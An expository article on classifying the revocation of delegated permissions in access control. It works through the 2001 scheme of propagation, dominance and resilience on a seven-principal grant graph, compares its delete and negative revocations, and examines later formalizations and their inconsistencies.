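# Classifying the revocation of delegated permissions by propagation, dominance, resilience and grant dependency

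## Delegated permissions, grant graphs and the origin of the classification

Access control is the branch of computer security concerned with who may do what to which resource, such as who may read a file, change a row in a database or call a payment service. In an ownership-based system, each resource has an owner, who starts with every right over it and can grant permissions to others. Commonly, the owner can also grant the right to pass a permission on. A colleague who receives this right can grant the permission to a third person without involving the owner, and if the third person receives the right too, they can grant the permission to a fourth. Eventually, many people may hold permissions granted by someone the owner has never dealt with.

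Revocation is the withdrawal of a permission that someone granted earlier. It is trivial with one owner and one recipient, but when recipients can pass the permission on, revoking it from someone in the middle of the chain raises the question of whether the people she granted it to should keep it. In an example for administrators from the database vendor Sybase, Jane has granted SELECT, the permission to read a table, to Mary, Mike and Beth, and Mike has granted it to Sarah and Alice. Revoking Jane's SELECT also revokes it from Mary, Mike and Beth. The administrator then has to look up what Mike granted, because Sarah and Alice hold the permission indirectly through Jane. Sybase recommends drawing a tree diagram for complex cases.

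Whether Sarah and Alice ought to lose their access depends on why Jane lost hers. Cramer, Van Hertum and colleagues (2014), in *Modelling Delegation and Revocation Schemes in IDP*, contrast two cases. In the first, an employee moves to another position in the company and no longer needs the permission, but nobody doubts her past decisions, so the people she admitted should keep their access. In the second, a user has abused his rights, and whoever trusted him now has reason to distrust the people he admitted as well. The recorded grants may be identical in both cases, so a system with only one kind of revocation will handle one of them wrongly. In the literature, a *revocation scheme* is any algorithm that determines which permissions are kept and which are removed.

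Revocation schemes can differ in what happens to people further down the chain, what happens to grants the target holds from other people, whether the target can get the permission back, and who may revoke it. *Revocations* (Hagström, Jajodia and colleagues, 2001) bases its classification on the first three, and other researchers added the fourth.

### Recording who granted what

A *principal* is a person, program or AI agent that can hold, pass on or revoke a permission. Each object has a *source of authority*, usually its owner, from whom every valid permission on the object ultimately derives. In the 2014 account by Cramer and colleagues, the system stores each authorization as a record (i, j, a, o, b₁, b₂): principal i issues something to principal j concerning action a on object o. The value b₁ is true for a permission and false for a prohibition. The value b₂ is true if j may pass the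 permission on. Rights over different objects, or to perform different actions, do not interact, so one can fix a and o and write (i, j, b₁, b₂). With ⊤ for true and ⊥ for false, this leaves the following records:

- (i, j, ⊤, ⊤): j may use the object and may grant the permission to others.
- (i, j, ⊤, ⊥): j may use the object but may not pass the permission on.
- (i, j, ⊥, ⊥): i forbids j the permission.

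The framework rules out the remaining combination, in which j would be forbidden the permission but could still give it to others. A positive record is a *grant*, and the right to make grants is the *delegation right*.

The 2001 framework was a little finer than the version with a single flag. *Technical report of "The Knowledge Base Paradigm Applied to Delegation Revocation"* (Cramer, Baniasadi and Van Hertum, 2019) describes each permission in that framework as having two flags besides its sign, one for the right to pass the permission on and another for the right to issue prohibitions. A table set out which permissions the holder of each permission could grant. A principal could therefore have the right to grant permissions without the right to issue prohibitions. The report also points out a suspected error in the original table, where one entry allows a principal who may issue prohibitions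 but not permissions to grant plain access. This contradicts the informal explanations in the 2001 paper. The single-flag version loses the distinction between the two rights, since anyone who may delegate may also forbid, but it is much easier to read and the reasoning about chains is the same.

### A graph of eight grants

A set of grants forms a directed graph, with a node for each principal and an arrow from each grantor to each recipient. Take a system with seven principals, in which H is the source of authority:

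```
H -------> A ---> D ...> F
|          |      |
|          v      |
|          C <----+
|          |
|          v
+--> B --> E
```

The solid arrows are grants with the delegation right: H→A, H→B, A→C, A→D, D→C, C→E and B→E. The dotted arrow D→F is a grant of access only. The record for H→A is (H, A, ⊤, ⊤), and the record for D→F is (D, F, ⊤, ⊥).

In this graph, C holds grants from both A and D, and E holds grants from both C and B, so the graph is not a tree. In a tree, everybody has a single grantor, and removing a grant leaves exactly the branch below it without support. The difficult cases arise where someone has more than one grantor. C and E would each still have a grant on record if one grantor withdrew, but how well supported that grant is depends on where its grantor got the permission.

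### Rooted chains and connectivity

A grant is valid only if the grantor has the right to make it, and that right must trace back to the owner. In the 2014 definition, a *rooted chain* for principal i is a sequence of principals p₁, …, pₙ such that p₁ is the source of authority, pₙ is i, and the record (pₖ, pₖ₊₁, ⊤, ⊤) is in place for every k with 1 ≤ k < n. A principal has the delegation right exactly when it has at least one rooted chain. A principal has access if it has the delegation right or if a principal with that right has granted it access.

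The set of principals who have the delegation right can be built step by step, without listing all the chains. The set starts with H. The first step adds everyone who holds a grant with the delegation right from H, namely A and B. The next adds everyone who holds such a grant from A or B, namely C, D and E. The process stops when a step adds nobody new. F is never added, because D's grant to F lacks the delegation right. Cramer and colleagues use this step-by-step form in their 2019 specification because first-order logic cannot express a definition over whole sequences of principals.

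Starting the procedure from H matters when two principals have granted the permission to each other and hold no grant from anyone else. Each has a grant that includes the delegation right, but neither has a rooted chain, so neither can use the permission or pass it on.

| Principal | Rooted chains | Principals on every chain |
|---|---|---|
| H | H | H |
| A | H→A | H, A |
| B | H→B | H, B |
| C | H→A→C; H→A→D→C | H, A, C |
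| D | H→A→D | H, A, D |
| E | H→B→E; H→A→C→E; H→A→D→C→E | H, E |
| F | none (access only, from D) | not applicable |

The 2019 report notes that the 2001 paper that introduced the classification used the notion of "having a permission" without formally defining it. It credits the definition to Aucher, Barker and colleagues, whose 2011 paper, *Dynamics in Delegation and Revocation Schemes*, gave the framework its first formal treatment in logic. Their definition also uses a rooted chain, but allows it to end in an access-only grant, so F would have the chain H→A→D→F. Under both definitions, F may use the object but may not grant the permission.

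The framework also requires the set of records to satisfy the *connectivity property*, which holds when, for every record (i, j, b₁, b₂), there is a rooted chain for i. This means that every recorded grant must come from someone who has the delegation right. The graph above satisfies the property because each of its grantors (H, A, B, C and D) has a rooted chain, but adding a record F→B would violate it.

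The property must hold after a revocation as well as before. Suppose A withdraws the grant to D and nothing else changes. D's only chain ran through that grant, so D no longer has a delegation right, but D→C and D→F are still on record. To restore the property, the system could delete these two grants, or it could preserve C's and F's permissions by replacing D with another grantor. Revocation schemes differ partly in which of these they do.

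Aucher and colleagues state as a theorem that all their revocation programs preserve connectivity. The specification in the 2019 paper was too complex for an automated theorem prover, so the paper instead reports a search for counterexamples, which found none in systems of up to eight principals, one more than in the graph here. Aucher and colleagues expect connectivity to be extremely difficult to guarantee in advance in highly distributed systems such as computing grids, and they relax the requirement to checking whether a given principal is part of a rooted chain. The classification is therefore best suited to the setting where it started, a database with one authoritative set of records.

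### Independence

The remaining notion concerns whether a principal could do without some other principal. Principal j is *independent* of principal i if there is a rooted chain p₁, …, pₙ for j with pₖ ≠ i for every k. Otherwise j depends on i. To test it, strike i out of the graph and see whether the arrows with the delegation right still lead from H to j. Equivalently, j depends on exactly the principals in the right-hand column of the table. (The 2014 definition adds that the chain must be active, meaning free of grants that a prohibition has blocked. With no prohibitions on record this makes no difference.)

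D depends on A because D's only chain is H→A→D. B is independent of A because the chain H→B does not include A. Nobody is independent of H, since every rooted chain starts at H.

C holds grants from A and D, but the grant from D does not protect it against A, because D has the permission only through A. C therefore depends on A, since both of its chains run through A, but is independent of D. E depends only on H and itself, because the chain H→B→E avoids A, C and D, and the chain H→A→C→E avoids B. Counting grantors would not distinguish C from E, since both have two.

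Principals also depend on themselves, since every chain for a principal ends with that principal, as Cramer, Van Hertum and colleagues note in *Resilient Delegation Revocation with Precedence for Predecessors is NP-Complete*. A rule that applies to "grants from anyone who depends on the revoker" therefore covers the revoker's own grants without a separate clause.

F has no rooted chain, so under the definition it is not independent of anyone, not even B, with whom it has no connection. This odd result is harmless because the definition concerns the right to delegate, which F does not have. F's access depends on D, A and H in the ordinary sense, because removing any of them leaves the grant D→F without backing.

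### The 2001 classification and the missing dimension

Åsa Hagström, Sushil Jajodia, Francesco Parisi-Presicce and Duminda Wijesekera presented their classification in 2001 at the IEEE's Computer Security Foundations Workshop. They mostly organized existing practice rather than inventing new kinds of revocation. According to the 2014 restatement, they based the classification on schemes that database management systems had already implemented, and these schemes came from four papers: one by Griffiths and Wade from 1976 on authorization in a relational database, a follow-up by Fagin from 1978, and two by Bertino, Jajodia and Samarati from 1996 and 1997. The 2001 paper added the observation that the schemes vary along separate dimensions, with two options on each.

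*Propagation* concerns how a revocation affects principals further down the chain. For example, A might revoke D's permission when C and F hold grants from D. A *local* revocation takes the permission from D only. A *global* one also takes it from everyone whose permission depended on D.

*Dominance* concerns whether a revocation also removes grants to the target from other grantors. If A revokes C's permission and C also has a grant from D, a *weak* revocation leaves D's grant in place, while a *strong* one removes it because D depends on A. If C revokes E's permission, even a strong revocation leaves B's grant to E in place, because B is independent of C.

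*Resilience* concerns whether the revocation lasts. A *delete* revocation erases the grant, and another principal may then grant the same permission again. A *negative* revocation keeps the grant on record but blocks it with a prohibition (a *negative authorization*), which can also suspend a permission temporarily.

Two options on each of three dimensions give eight schemes, with names such as "weak local delete" and "strong global negative".

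The dimensions have held up better than the definitions of the eight schemes, which were only semi-formal. In *Postulates for Revocation Schemes*, Cramer and Casini add that the framework took over design decisions from the database systems, often without fully justifying them. They also find situations in which a principal keeps access that the revocation was supposed to remove. Their replacement keeps propagation, dominance and resilience as its dimensions, but adds a third option to dominance.

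*Revocation in the privilege calculus*, which extends the classification to permissions issued as certificates, lists its three dimensions as resilience, propagation and dominance. A fourth dimension, *grant dependency*, concerns who may revoke, and comes from Barka and Sandhu's 2000 work on delegation between users in role-based systems. Zhang, Ahn and Chu combined it with propagation and dominance in 2003, but left out resilience because they did not consider negative authorizations. Under *grant-dependent* revocation, only A may withdraw the grant A→C. *Grant-independent* revocation also lets certain others withdraw it, and H, who gave A the permission, is an obvious candidate.

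## Four ways to delete a grant, worked on one graph

When a delete revocation erases a grant, other grants may lose their support, or the target may still hold a second grant that works just as well. Propagation and dominance determine how the system handles these cases, which gives four schemes: weak local, weak global, strong local and strong global delete. In all four, a revoker i withdraws a grant from a target j.

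### Reasons for each choice

Aucher and colleagues distinguish two groups of principals whom a revocation can affect besides the target. Propagation concerns those *reachable* from the target through a series of grants. Dominance concerns those who depend on the revoker and have granted the target the same permission. If A revokes D's permission, C, E and F are reachable and the second group is empty. If A revokes C's permission, only E is reachable, and D is in the second group.

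A revoker chooses local revocation if he still trusts the target's past decisions, as when an employee changes posts, and global revocation if he doesn't, as when a user abuses his rights. When A revokes D's permission, this choice determines whether F keeps access.

The choice between weak and strong revocation depends on whether the revoker wants to override other people. A weak revocation removes only the revoker's own grant. If A has stopped working with C but D has not, A probably wants a weak revocation. If A thinks C is dangerous, a weak revocation is not enough, because C can still use D's grant. Cramer and colleagues (2014) note that people usually apply strong revocations to principals they distrust, whose rights they want to restrict as much as possible.

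The reason for a revocation may settle whether the delete should be local or global without settling whether it should be weak or strong. Suppose the employee who changes posts also holds a grant from a colleague in her old department, who got the permission from the same manager. A weak local delete by the manager would leave the employee with access she no longer needs. The manager would have to use a strong local delete, even though nobody distrusts her.

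### The steps of the four schemes

Aucher and colleagues list three conditions from the 2001 paper that a weak local delete must satisfy. Afterwards, i no longer grants j the permission, grants to j from other principals are intact, and everybody except j has the same permissions as before. Principals directly after j in the graph may, however, have a new grantor. In the 2014 restatement by Cramer and colleagues, a *weak local delete* has three steps:

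1. Delete the grant i→j.
2. If this causes j to lose the delegation right, delete every grant that j has made.
3. For each grant j→k deleted in step 2, issue a grant i→k of the same kind.

Step 2 restores the connectivity property, which requires every grantor on record to have the delegation right. Step 3 then protects the people j had admitted by adding new records, called *replacement grants*, that make i their grantor instead.

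A *strong local delete* has one additional step:

1. Delete the grant i→j.
2. Delete every other grant k→j whose grantor k is not independent of i.
3. If steps 1 and 2 cause j to lose the delegation right, delete every grant that j has made.
4. For each grant j→k deleted in step 3, issue a grant i→k of the same kind.

A *weak global delete* issues no replacements, so the loss can travel:

1. Delete the grant i→j.
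2. Delete every grant made by a principal who has lost the delegation right, and repeat this until nobody else loses it.

A *strong global delete* repeats two kinds of deletion:

1. Delete the grant i→j.
2. Repeat the following until neither deletes anything more:
   - (a) Delete every grant made by a principal who has lost the delegation right.
   - (b) Delete every grant k→l where l has lost the delegation right and k is not independent of i.

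Part (a) makes the scheme global, and part (b) is supposed to make it strong. Part (b) is ambiguous, so the two revocations below start with the other three schemes.

### A revokes D

D's only rooted chain is H→A→D, so D loses the delegation right as soon as the system deletes A→D. All the schemes must then remove D's own grants, D→C and D→F.

Under a weak local delete, A issues replacements for both. The replacement for D→C would be a grant A→C with the delegation right, which is already on record, so nothing changes there. The replacement for D→F is new. D had given F access without the delegation right, so A→F gives F the same. The graph now contains six grants:

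```
H -------> A ...> F
|          |
|          v
|          C
|          |
|          v
+--> B --> E
```

D has lost access and everyone else has kept it. However, the records now list A as the grantor of F's permission, though D made that decision and A may never have heard of F. If A grants D the permission again, D→F does not come back, and F continues to hold the permission from A.

Under a weak global delete, the system removes the same three grants (A→D, D→C and D→F) and issues no replacement. F has no other grantor and loses access. C loses its grant from D but keeps the one from A, and therefore the rooted chain H→A→C. The repetition in step 2 stops at this point, so E is unaffected too. A global revocation removes only those downstream of the target who have no other support.

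A strong local delete has the same result here as a weak local one, because its additional step is to look for other grants to D, and there are none.

### A revokes C

C holds grants from A and D. A weak delete of A→C leaves D→C in place, so C still has the delegation right through H→A→D→C, and C's own grant to E also stays. Whether the weak delete is local or global, the system erases one record and nobody loses any permission.

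The revocation still makes C more vulnerable, because C now depends on D as well as on H and A. If A then performs a weak global delete on D, C loses its access too. A could therefore remove C's access using only weak deletes, but D and F would also lose theirs.

A strong local delete removes C without harming D or F. Its second step asks whether D is independent of A. D is not, so the system deletes D→C along with A→C. C now has no rooted chain, and the system also deletes C→E and issues A→E as a replacement:

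```
H -------> A ---> D ...> F
|          |
|          |
|          |
|          v
+--> B --> E
```

E would have kept the permission without this replacement, because E still had the grant from B. But before the revocation E had two grantors, and could have lost B's grant without losing the permission. The replacement preserves this backup, so if H later revokes B's permission, E will still have the chain H→A→E.

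### Two readings of strong global delete

Under the 2014 wording, a strong global delete on C removes less than a strong local one, although one would expect it to remove at least as much. The system first deletes A→C. C still has the delegation right through D, so neither part of step 2 applies to C. Part (b) would remove D's grant only if C had already lost the delegation right, and D's grant prevents that, so C keeps the permission.

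On this *narrow reading*, the system removes further grants only from principals who have already lost the delegation right. Part (b) can then affect only those grants that give access without the delegation right. A principal who has lost the delegation right has no rooted chain, so nobody who still has the right can be giving it to them. Any remaining grant that would carry the right comes from someone who has lost it too, and part (a) deletes that grant anyway.

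This would matter if, for example, C had also granted D access without the delegation right. A weak global delete of A→D would then take away D's delegation right but leave D with access through C. On the narrow reading, a strong global delete would also remove C's grant to D, because C depends on A. The wording therefore has some effect, but it does not achieve the purpose of a strong revocation.

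The 2019 restatement by Cramer and colleagues refers to a principal who loses "a permission" instead of the delegation right. This extends the rule to principals who lose plain access. It does not resolve the case of C, who has lost a grant from A but still holds the full permission through D.

On the *broad reading*, whenever the revocation deletes any grant to a principal, the system also deletes every other grant to that principal whose grantor is not independent of the revoker. When A revokes C, the system deletes A→C, then D→C because D depends on A, and then C→E because C no longer has the delegation right. E has now lost a grant, so the system checks E's other grantor, B. B is independent of A, so B→E stays. Only C loses the permission.

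The broad reading has a stranger effect when A revokes D:

1. The system deletes A→D, and D loses the delegation right.
2. It deletes D→C and D→F, since D can no longer be a grantor.
3. C has now lost a grant. C's other grantor is A, and A is not independent of A, so the system deletes A→C.
4. C loses the delegation right, and the system deletes C→E.
5. E keeps the grant from B, who is independent of A.

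Only H→A, H→B and B→E remain. C has lost the permission that A granted it directly, even though A did not revoke it, because D had also granted C the same permission.

| Scheme | A revokes D | A revokes C |
|---|---|---|
| Weak local | D loses access; A→F replaces D→F | nobody loses access |
| Weak global | D and F lose access | nobody loses access |
| Strong local | D loses access; A→F replaces D→F | C loses access; A→E replaces C→E |
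| Strong global, narrow reading | D and F lose access | nobody loses access |
| Strong global, broad reading | C, D and F lose access | C loses access |

The evidence favours the broad reading of the 2001 scheme. In an example from Cramer and Casini, a user A grants a permission to B and C, B also grants it to C, and A then performs a strong global delete on B. They report that C loses access under the 2001 framework. C's situation is the same as in the revocation of D above, and only the broad reading produces this result. The 2014 account also supports this reading. Cramer and colleagues explain there that they deliberately made the strong global delete remove dependent grants to the target's descendants as well as to the target, in line with the 2001 and 2011 definitions. Their code applies the rule to a principal who has lost any grant, regardless of how their numbered steps are worded.

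It is less clear that anybody should want this scheme. The 2014 authors doubt it. They see no reason why someone with a chain that avoids the distrusted principal should lose his rights merely because he has another chain that includes that principal. C is such a case when A revokes D, since H→A→C does not pass through D. Cramer and Casini object on different grounds. Dominance is supposed to concern only what happens to other people's grants to the target. If nobody else has granted the target anything, strong and weak global delete should have the same result, and in their example they do not. (The outcome also depends on whether the target made the grant before or after the revocation, which is a further fault.)

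The damage is worst when the owner is the revoker, because everyone depends on the owner. Suppose H performs a strong global delete on A. A, C and D lose the delegation right, and the system deletes C→E along with their other grants. B still has a grant from H, but because B depends on H, on the broad reading the system also deletes B→E, and E loses all access. Only H and B keep access. Under a weak global delete, E would have kept B's grant.

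The 2014 paper favors a version that applies the strong step only to the target. If A revoked D, C would keep A's grant. If A revoked C, the system would remove D's grant to C, and C would lose the permission. Both results seem right, and the version has no obvious drawback for the revoker. But it is a proposed change to the scheme, so from here on *strong global delete* means the broad reading, and "not independent of the revoker" includes the revoker.

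### The definitions as executable rules

Many of these details came to light because Cramer and colleagues had to write the schemes in a form a computer could run. They used IDP, a *knowledge base system*. The programmer describes the domain in an extended first-order logic, and the system applies various kinds of inference to the description. The 2011 formalization by Aucher and colleagues had a separate program for each scheme. The 2014 version specifies the dimensions, and IDP derives what each scheme does.

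The description records which grants are in place at each point in time. A grant is in place at time t+1 if it was in place at time t and the system has not deleted it, or if the system has newly issued it. Four rules determine the deletions:

1. Delete i→j if i performs any of the four deletes on j.
2. Delete j→k if j will have no rooted chain at time t+1.
3. Delete k→j if i performs a strong local delete on j and k is not independent of i.
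4. Delete z→w if i performs a strong global delete, the system is deleting some grant to w, and z is not independent of i.

The fourth rule is the broad reading because it refers to any deleted grant to w, whether or not w has lost the delegation right. The version preferred in the 2014 paper would drop this rule and extend the third to strong global deletes. Both strong schemes would then share a single rule, as one might expect if dominance is a separate dimension.

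These rules do not distinguish weak local from weak global delete. The difference comes entirely from another rule, which issues the replacement grants: if i performs a local delete on j, and j will have no rooted chain at time t+1, then every grant j→k produces a grant i→k. Suppose D had given F the delegation right and F had granted the permission to a further principal, G. After a local delete of D by A, F would have a rooted chain through the replacement A→F, so the second rule would leave F→G in place. After a global delete, F would have no rooted chain, and the second rule would delete F→G. Because the replacement grants preserve these chains, the system needs no separate instruction to stop a local delete after its target.

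The rules look circular because which grants the system deletes and who will have a rooted chain depend on each other. IDP can handle this because it supports *inductive definitions*, in which something is true only if the rules can build it up from what is already established, just as rooted chains are built step by step from H.

An ordinary "if and only if" would not be enough. Cramer and colleagues show this with a definition of reachability in a graph. One node reaches another if there is an edge between them, or if it reaches a third node that reaches the other. Written as an equivalence, this definition would allow every node to reach every other in a graph with no edges, because each claim supports the rest. In access control, the same mistake would validate two principals who hold grants only from each other.

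Turning the definitions into code left at least one discrepancy. In the 2014 listing as printed, the rule for independence requires the earlier links of a chain to avoid the revoker, but not the last one. A principal can therefore count as independent of itself, which contradicts the definition in the same paper. If A performs a strong global delete on D under that rule, A→C survives and C keeps the permission. The 2019 code by Cramer and colleagues also requires the two principals to be different, so C loses the permission, as in Cramer and Casini's example.

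The 2019 code also treats replacements differently. The prose definition still has the revoker replace every grant that the target loses the right to make, but the code issues a replacement only if the recipient would otherwise have no valid grantor for that permission. When A performs a strong local delete on C, E still has B's grant, so the code creates no A→E. E's access is unaffected at first, but if H later revokes B's permission, E loses access under the 2019 code and keeps it under the 2014 code. The prose definition is preferable if a local revocation should leave recipients such as E as secure as before, while the code creates fewer grants that the revoker never chose to make.

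The 2019 version restores the original framework's two separate flags, so a principal can lose a stronger permission and still hold a weaker one from someone else. The system then removes the grants that this principal may no longer make, and replaces each with the strongest weaker grant that the principal may still make. In the report's example, the target is left with plain access, which doesn't allow it to grant anything, so the system removes its grants and the target issues no replacements. In a local delete, the revoker still issues replacements.

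Because the description is separate from the program that uses it, the same rules can serve several purposes. IDP can work out the next graph from a graph and an action, and repeat this to simulate a series of grants and revocations. It can also check whether someone currently has access.

A revoker might get the most use out of running the rules backwards, where a principal specifies an outcome and IDP finds the actions that produce it. Suppose A wants D to lose access and F to keep it. Of the four deletes, only the weak and strong local deletes on D achieve this. If A wants to remove C and leave everyone else's access alone, the strong local and strong global deletes on C both work, but the global delete works only because B supports E.

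Cramer and colleagues also suggest assigning a cost to each change in someone's permissions and choosing the action with the lowest cost. If each principal who loses access counts as one, a strong local delete on C removes C at a cost of one. A strong global delete on D also removes C, but at a cost of three. Cramer and colleagues describe their system as a proof of concept, but a search of this kind would show an administrator that a weak delete on C achieves nothing, or that a strong global delete on D also removes C's access.

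## Blocking a grant instead of deleting it

A delete revocation lasts only until someone grants the permission again. If A deletes the grant to D on Monday and B grants D the same permission on Tuesday, D has it back, and there is no record that A objected. After a delete, "no trace remains" of the original grant or its revocation, according to the 2001 paper as quoted by Cramer and Casini.

A negative revocation blocks a grant without deleting any records. A adds a negative authorization, or *prohibition*, written (A, D, ⊥, ⊥), which forbids D the permission. A's grant to D stays on record but has no effect. The prohibition remains until someone withdraws it.

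According to the 2019 report by Cramer and colleagues, the 2001 paper gives two motives for prohibitions: to make a revocation last and to suspend someone temporarily. Cramer and colleagues illustrate the first in their NP-completeness paper with Alice, who distrusts Bob and wants to do all she can to keep him from accessing a file. Deleting her grant to Bob isn't enough, because anyone to whom she gave the delegation right could grant him access again. The second motive applies when, for example, A wants D to lose access during an investigation. It then helps if all of D's grants are still on record when the investigation ends.

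Alice needs a block that other people cannot get around, while A needs one that is easy to lift without side effects. How well a prohibition meets Alice's need depends on whether a prohibition from one principal overrides a grant from another, which the 2001 paper left open. Until we take up that question below, we assume that it does not, as Cramer and colleagues do in both 2014 and 2019.

### Active and inactive grants

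A grant is *inactive* if it is on record but currently has no effect. This can happen directly, when the grantor has also issued a prohibition to the same recipient, or indirectly, when the grantor no longer has a working delegation right. In 2014, Cramer and colleagues covered both cases by adding a condition to the definition of a rooted chain. An *active rooted chain* is a rooted chain p₁, …, pₙ in which no principal has issued a prohibition to the next, so (pₖ, pₖ₊₁, ⊥, ⊥) is not in place for any k with 1 ≤ k < n.

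A principal now has the delegation right exactly when it has an active rooted chain. A single prohibition can therefore make many grants inactive, and the system only has to recompute which principals have an active chain, without listing the affected grants.

The 2014 wording has a gap for grants that give access only. It allows a principal to use the object if someone with an active rooted chain has granted it access, even if the same person has also prohibited that access. If D issued a prohibition to F, F would still have access, because D→F is on record and D has an active chain. The code in the same paper does check for the prohibition, so F loses access there, which is surely the intended result.

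### Four deletes become eight schemes

Each of the four deletes has a negative counterpart that blocks the grants the delete would erase, which gives the classification its eight schemes. The last column of the table applies when the revocation takes the delegation right away from the target.

| Scheme | Revoker's grant to the target | Grants to the target from others who depend on the revoker | Principals downstream of the target |
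|---|---|---|---|
| Weak local delete | erased | unaffected | keep the permission, through replacement grants |
| Weak global delete | erased | unaffected | lose it unless they have other support |
| Strong local delete | erased | erased | keep the permission, through replacement grants |
| Strong global delete | erased | erased | lose it unless someone independent of the revoker also supports them |
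| Weak local negative | blocked | unaffected | keep the permission, through replacement grants |
| Weak global negative | blocked | unaffected | lose it unless they have other support |
| Strong local negative | blocked | blocked | keep the permission, through replacement grants |
| Strong global negative | blocked | blocked | lose it unless someone independent of the revoker also supports them |

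A negative revocation leaves the same people with access as the corresponding delete, but the two differ in what happens when someone later makes a new grant. Aucher and colleagues leave out this difference when they describe the outcomes as exactly the same, except that it is easier to return to the earlier state after a negative revocation.

The last row follows the 2019 code by Cramer and colleagues, which applies the broad reading of the strong global delete to prohibitions as well. A strong global negative by A on D therefore removes C's permission too. The NP-completeness paper by Cramer and colleagues describes the 2001 scheme more narrowly. In that version, the prohibition blocks grants to D from principals who depend on A, and then any grants whose grantors have lost their own support. It does not block A→C, so C keeps the permission. The narrower version seems better, for the same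 reasons as for the delete.

### A suspends D

Suppose A performs a weak global negative on D. The system adds (A, D, ⊥, ⊥), which makes A→D inactive. D's only rooted chain was H→A→D, so this leaves D without an active rooted chain, and D→C and D→F become inactive too. D and F lose access. C and E keep their access because C still has the chain H→A→C.

A weak local negative issues replacement grants, as the weak local delete does. A→C is already on record, so the only new grant is A→F. D loses access and F keeps it.

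| Record | After the weak global negative | After the weak local negative |
|---|---|---|
| H→A, H→B, A→C, C→E, B→E | active | active |
| A→D | inactive | inactive |
| D→C, D→F | inactive | inactive |
| A→F | not on record | active |
| Prohibition from A to D | in force | in force |

A can undo the global version just by withdrawing the prohibition. A→D becomes active, D has a rooted chain again, and D→C and D→F work as before. The graph contains the same eight grants as at the start. After a weak global delete, by contrast, a new grant from A would restore D's permission but not F's, and D would have to make both lost grants again.

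The original 2001 framework allowed a principal to delete a prohibition, but Cramer and colleagues noted in 2019 that it did not define how to undo a negative revocation. They had added this *undo operation* in 2014 but left it out of the 2019 specification to stay close to the original. Under the 2019 rules, a grant that becomes inactive therefore stays inactive.

### Why replacement grants need labels

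Undoing the local version takes more care, because the system has added a grant as well as a prohibition. If A withdrew only the prohibition, A→F would stay on record next to D→F. F would have access either way, so people might not notice the extra grant. But suppose A later finds that D has been abusing the permission after all, and performs a weak global delete on D to remove D and the people D admitted. F would keep access through A→F, which was added only to preserve F's access while D was suspended.

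Removing every grant A made that matches one of D's would also be wrong, because it would delete A→C, which A had made long before, and leave C dependent on D.

Cramer and colleagues solve this by labelling each replacement grant with the prohibition it depends on. When A withdraws the prohibition, the system deletes the grants that carry its label. In the example, A→F has a label, but A→C must not have one because A had already issued that grant. The 2014 wording of the local scheme still has A issue a replacement for D→C, although the data model in the same paper allows only one positive grant from A to C. If an implementation simply labelled the existing grant, withdrawing the prohibition would delete A's original grant, so the implementation must check whether the grant already exists before adding a label.

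The 2019 code avoids this particular problem. C still has an active grantor in A, so the code issues no replacement for D→C.

Undoing the suspension is harder if A had originally given C access without the delegation right. The replacement for D→C would then be stronger than A's original grant, and deleting it would leave C without any grant from A. The system would therefore have to remember the weaker grant and restore it. A similar problem arises if A decides during D's suspension that F should have access in any case. A→F is already recorded with a label, and the undo will delete the grant unless A's decision removes that label.

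Of the four schemes, only the weak global negative adds nothing but the revoker's own prohibition. The strong schemes can add others. In the formalization by Aucher and colleagues, as Cramer and colleagues describe it, a strong global negative from A on C also creates a prohibition against C from every principal who is not independent of A. One of these comes from D and blocks D→C. D never decided to forbid C anything, so an undo has to remove this prohibition too. If D had already forbidden C the permission for its own reasons, that earlier prohibition should stay.

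### Deleting while a grant is blocked

Blocked grants also affect later deletions. In their 2019 report, Cramer and colleagues distinguish the connectivity property, which concerns all records, from an *active-connectivity property*, which requires every active record to come from someone who actively has the right to issue it. While D is suspended, a grant from D still satisfies the connectivity property because D still has a rooted chain on record, though an inactive one. According to a comment in the code, even an inactive chain can prevent a deletion.

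Suppose A suspends D with a weak global negative and then performs a weak global delete on C. The system deletes A→C, leaving C with only the inactive grant D→C, so C loses access. But the inactive chain H→A→D→C still reaches C, so the system keeps C→E as an inactive grant. With the 2014 undo operation, C would regain the permission as soon as A lifted D's suspension, and C→E would become active again.

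This is consistent, because a weak delete on C is not meant to override D's grant. The result could still surprise A, who deleted C's permission, saw C lose access, and later restored someone else's permission.

### Whose grants a prohibition blocks

If D holds a prohibition from A and a grant from B, the system needs a rule to resolve the conflict. The NP-completeness paper by Cramer and colleagues takes its definitions of the possible rules from Ruan and Varadharajan. Under *positive-takes-precedence*, a prohibition from A to D directly blocks only A's own grant to D. Under *negative-takes-precedence*, it blocks every grant to D, whoever made it. An active rooted chain would then require that nobody has forbidden pₖ₊₁ the permission, not just that pₖ hasn't.

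The difference appears when somebody grants D the permission after A's revocation. Suppose this grant includes the delegation right. The strong negative in the table is the local one, so C can still make grants.

| New grant to D from | Positive takes precedence, A used a weak negative | Positive takes precedence, A used a strong local negative | Negative takes precedence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | no effect | no effect | no effect |
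| C, who depends on A | D regains the permission | no effect | no effect |
| B, who is independent of A | D regains the permission | D regains the permission | no effect |
| H, the owner | D regains the permission | D regains the permission | no effect |

If positive grants take precedence, a weak negative protects A only against A's own later grants. This prompts the objection that a weak resilient revocation is a contradiction in terms. Such a revocation can still suspend D's access, but anyone else with the delegation right can restore it at any time.

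B's grant may also restore more access than B intended. After a weak global negative, it gives D the active chain H→B→D. Under the 2014 definition, D→C and D→F then become active again, so F regains access even if B never considered F. Under the 2019 rules, these two grants stay inactive and only D regains access.

Sources disagree about whether C can still make an effective grant to D after A issues a strong negative. The table follows the NP-completeness paper, in which the order of grants and prohibitions makes no difference, so A's prohibition also covers grants that A's dependents make later. The 2019 code by Cramer and colleagues blocks only the grants to D that are on record when A acts, so a later grant from C would work. This fits their remark that prohibitions have no resilient effect when positive grants take precedence, but it also means Alice's precaution against Bob would fail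 as soon as one of her dependents made a new grant.

If prohibitions take precedence, the revocation lasts and, according to the 2019 report, weak and strong negatives become equivalent. A single prohibition already blocks all grants to the target, so a strong negative adds nothing. This reduces the four negatives to two. Cramer and Casini go further and count only four schemes in total under this rule, all of them strong. It is not obvious why a rule about prohibitions should also merge the weak and strong deletes, which do not use prohibitions.

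The drawback of this rule is that a principal's position in the chain no longer matters. H owns the object but cannot readmit D while A's prohibition is in force. In the version with a single flag, anyone with the delegation right can also issue prohibitions, and the connectivity property does not stop C from issuing one against A. If C did so, H→A would become inactive, and A, C, D and F would lose access, while only H, B and E would keep it. The original framework's separate flag for prohibitions offered some protection against this.

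Aucher and colleagues describe their framework as one in which negative permissions dominate positive ones, but their formula for a rooted chain does not always enforce that rule. It checks each grant only against a prohibition from the same grantor to the same recipient. If A forbids D the permission and B grants it, the chain H→B→D still satisfies the formula, so D has access, just as under positive-takes-precedence.

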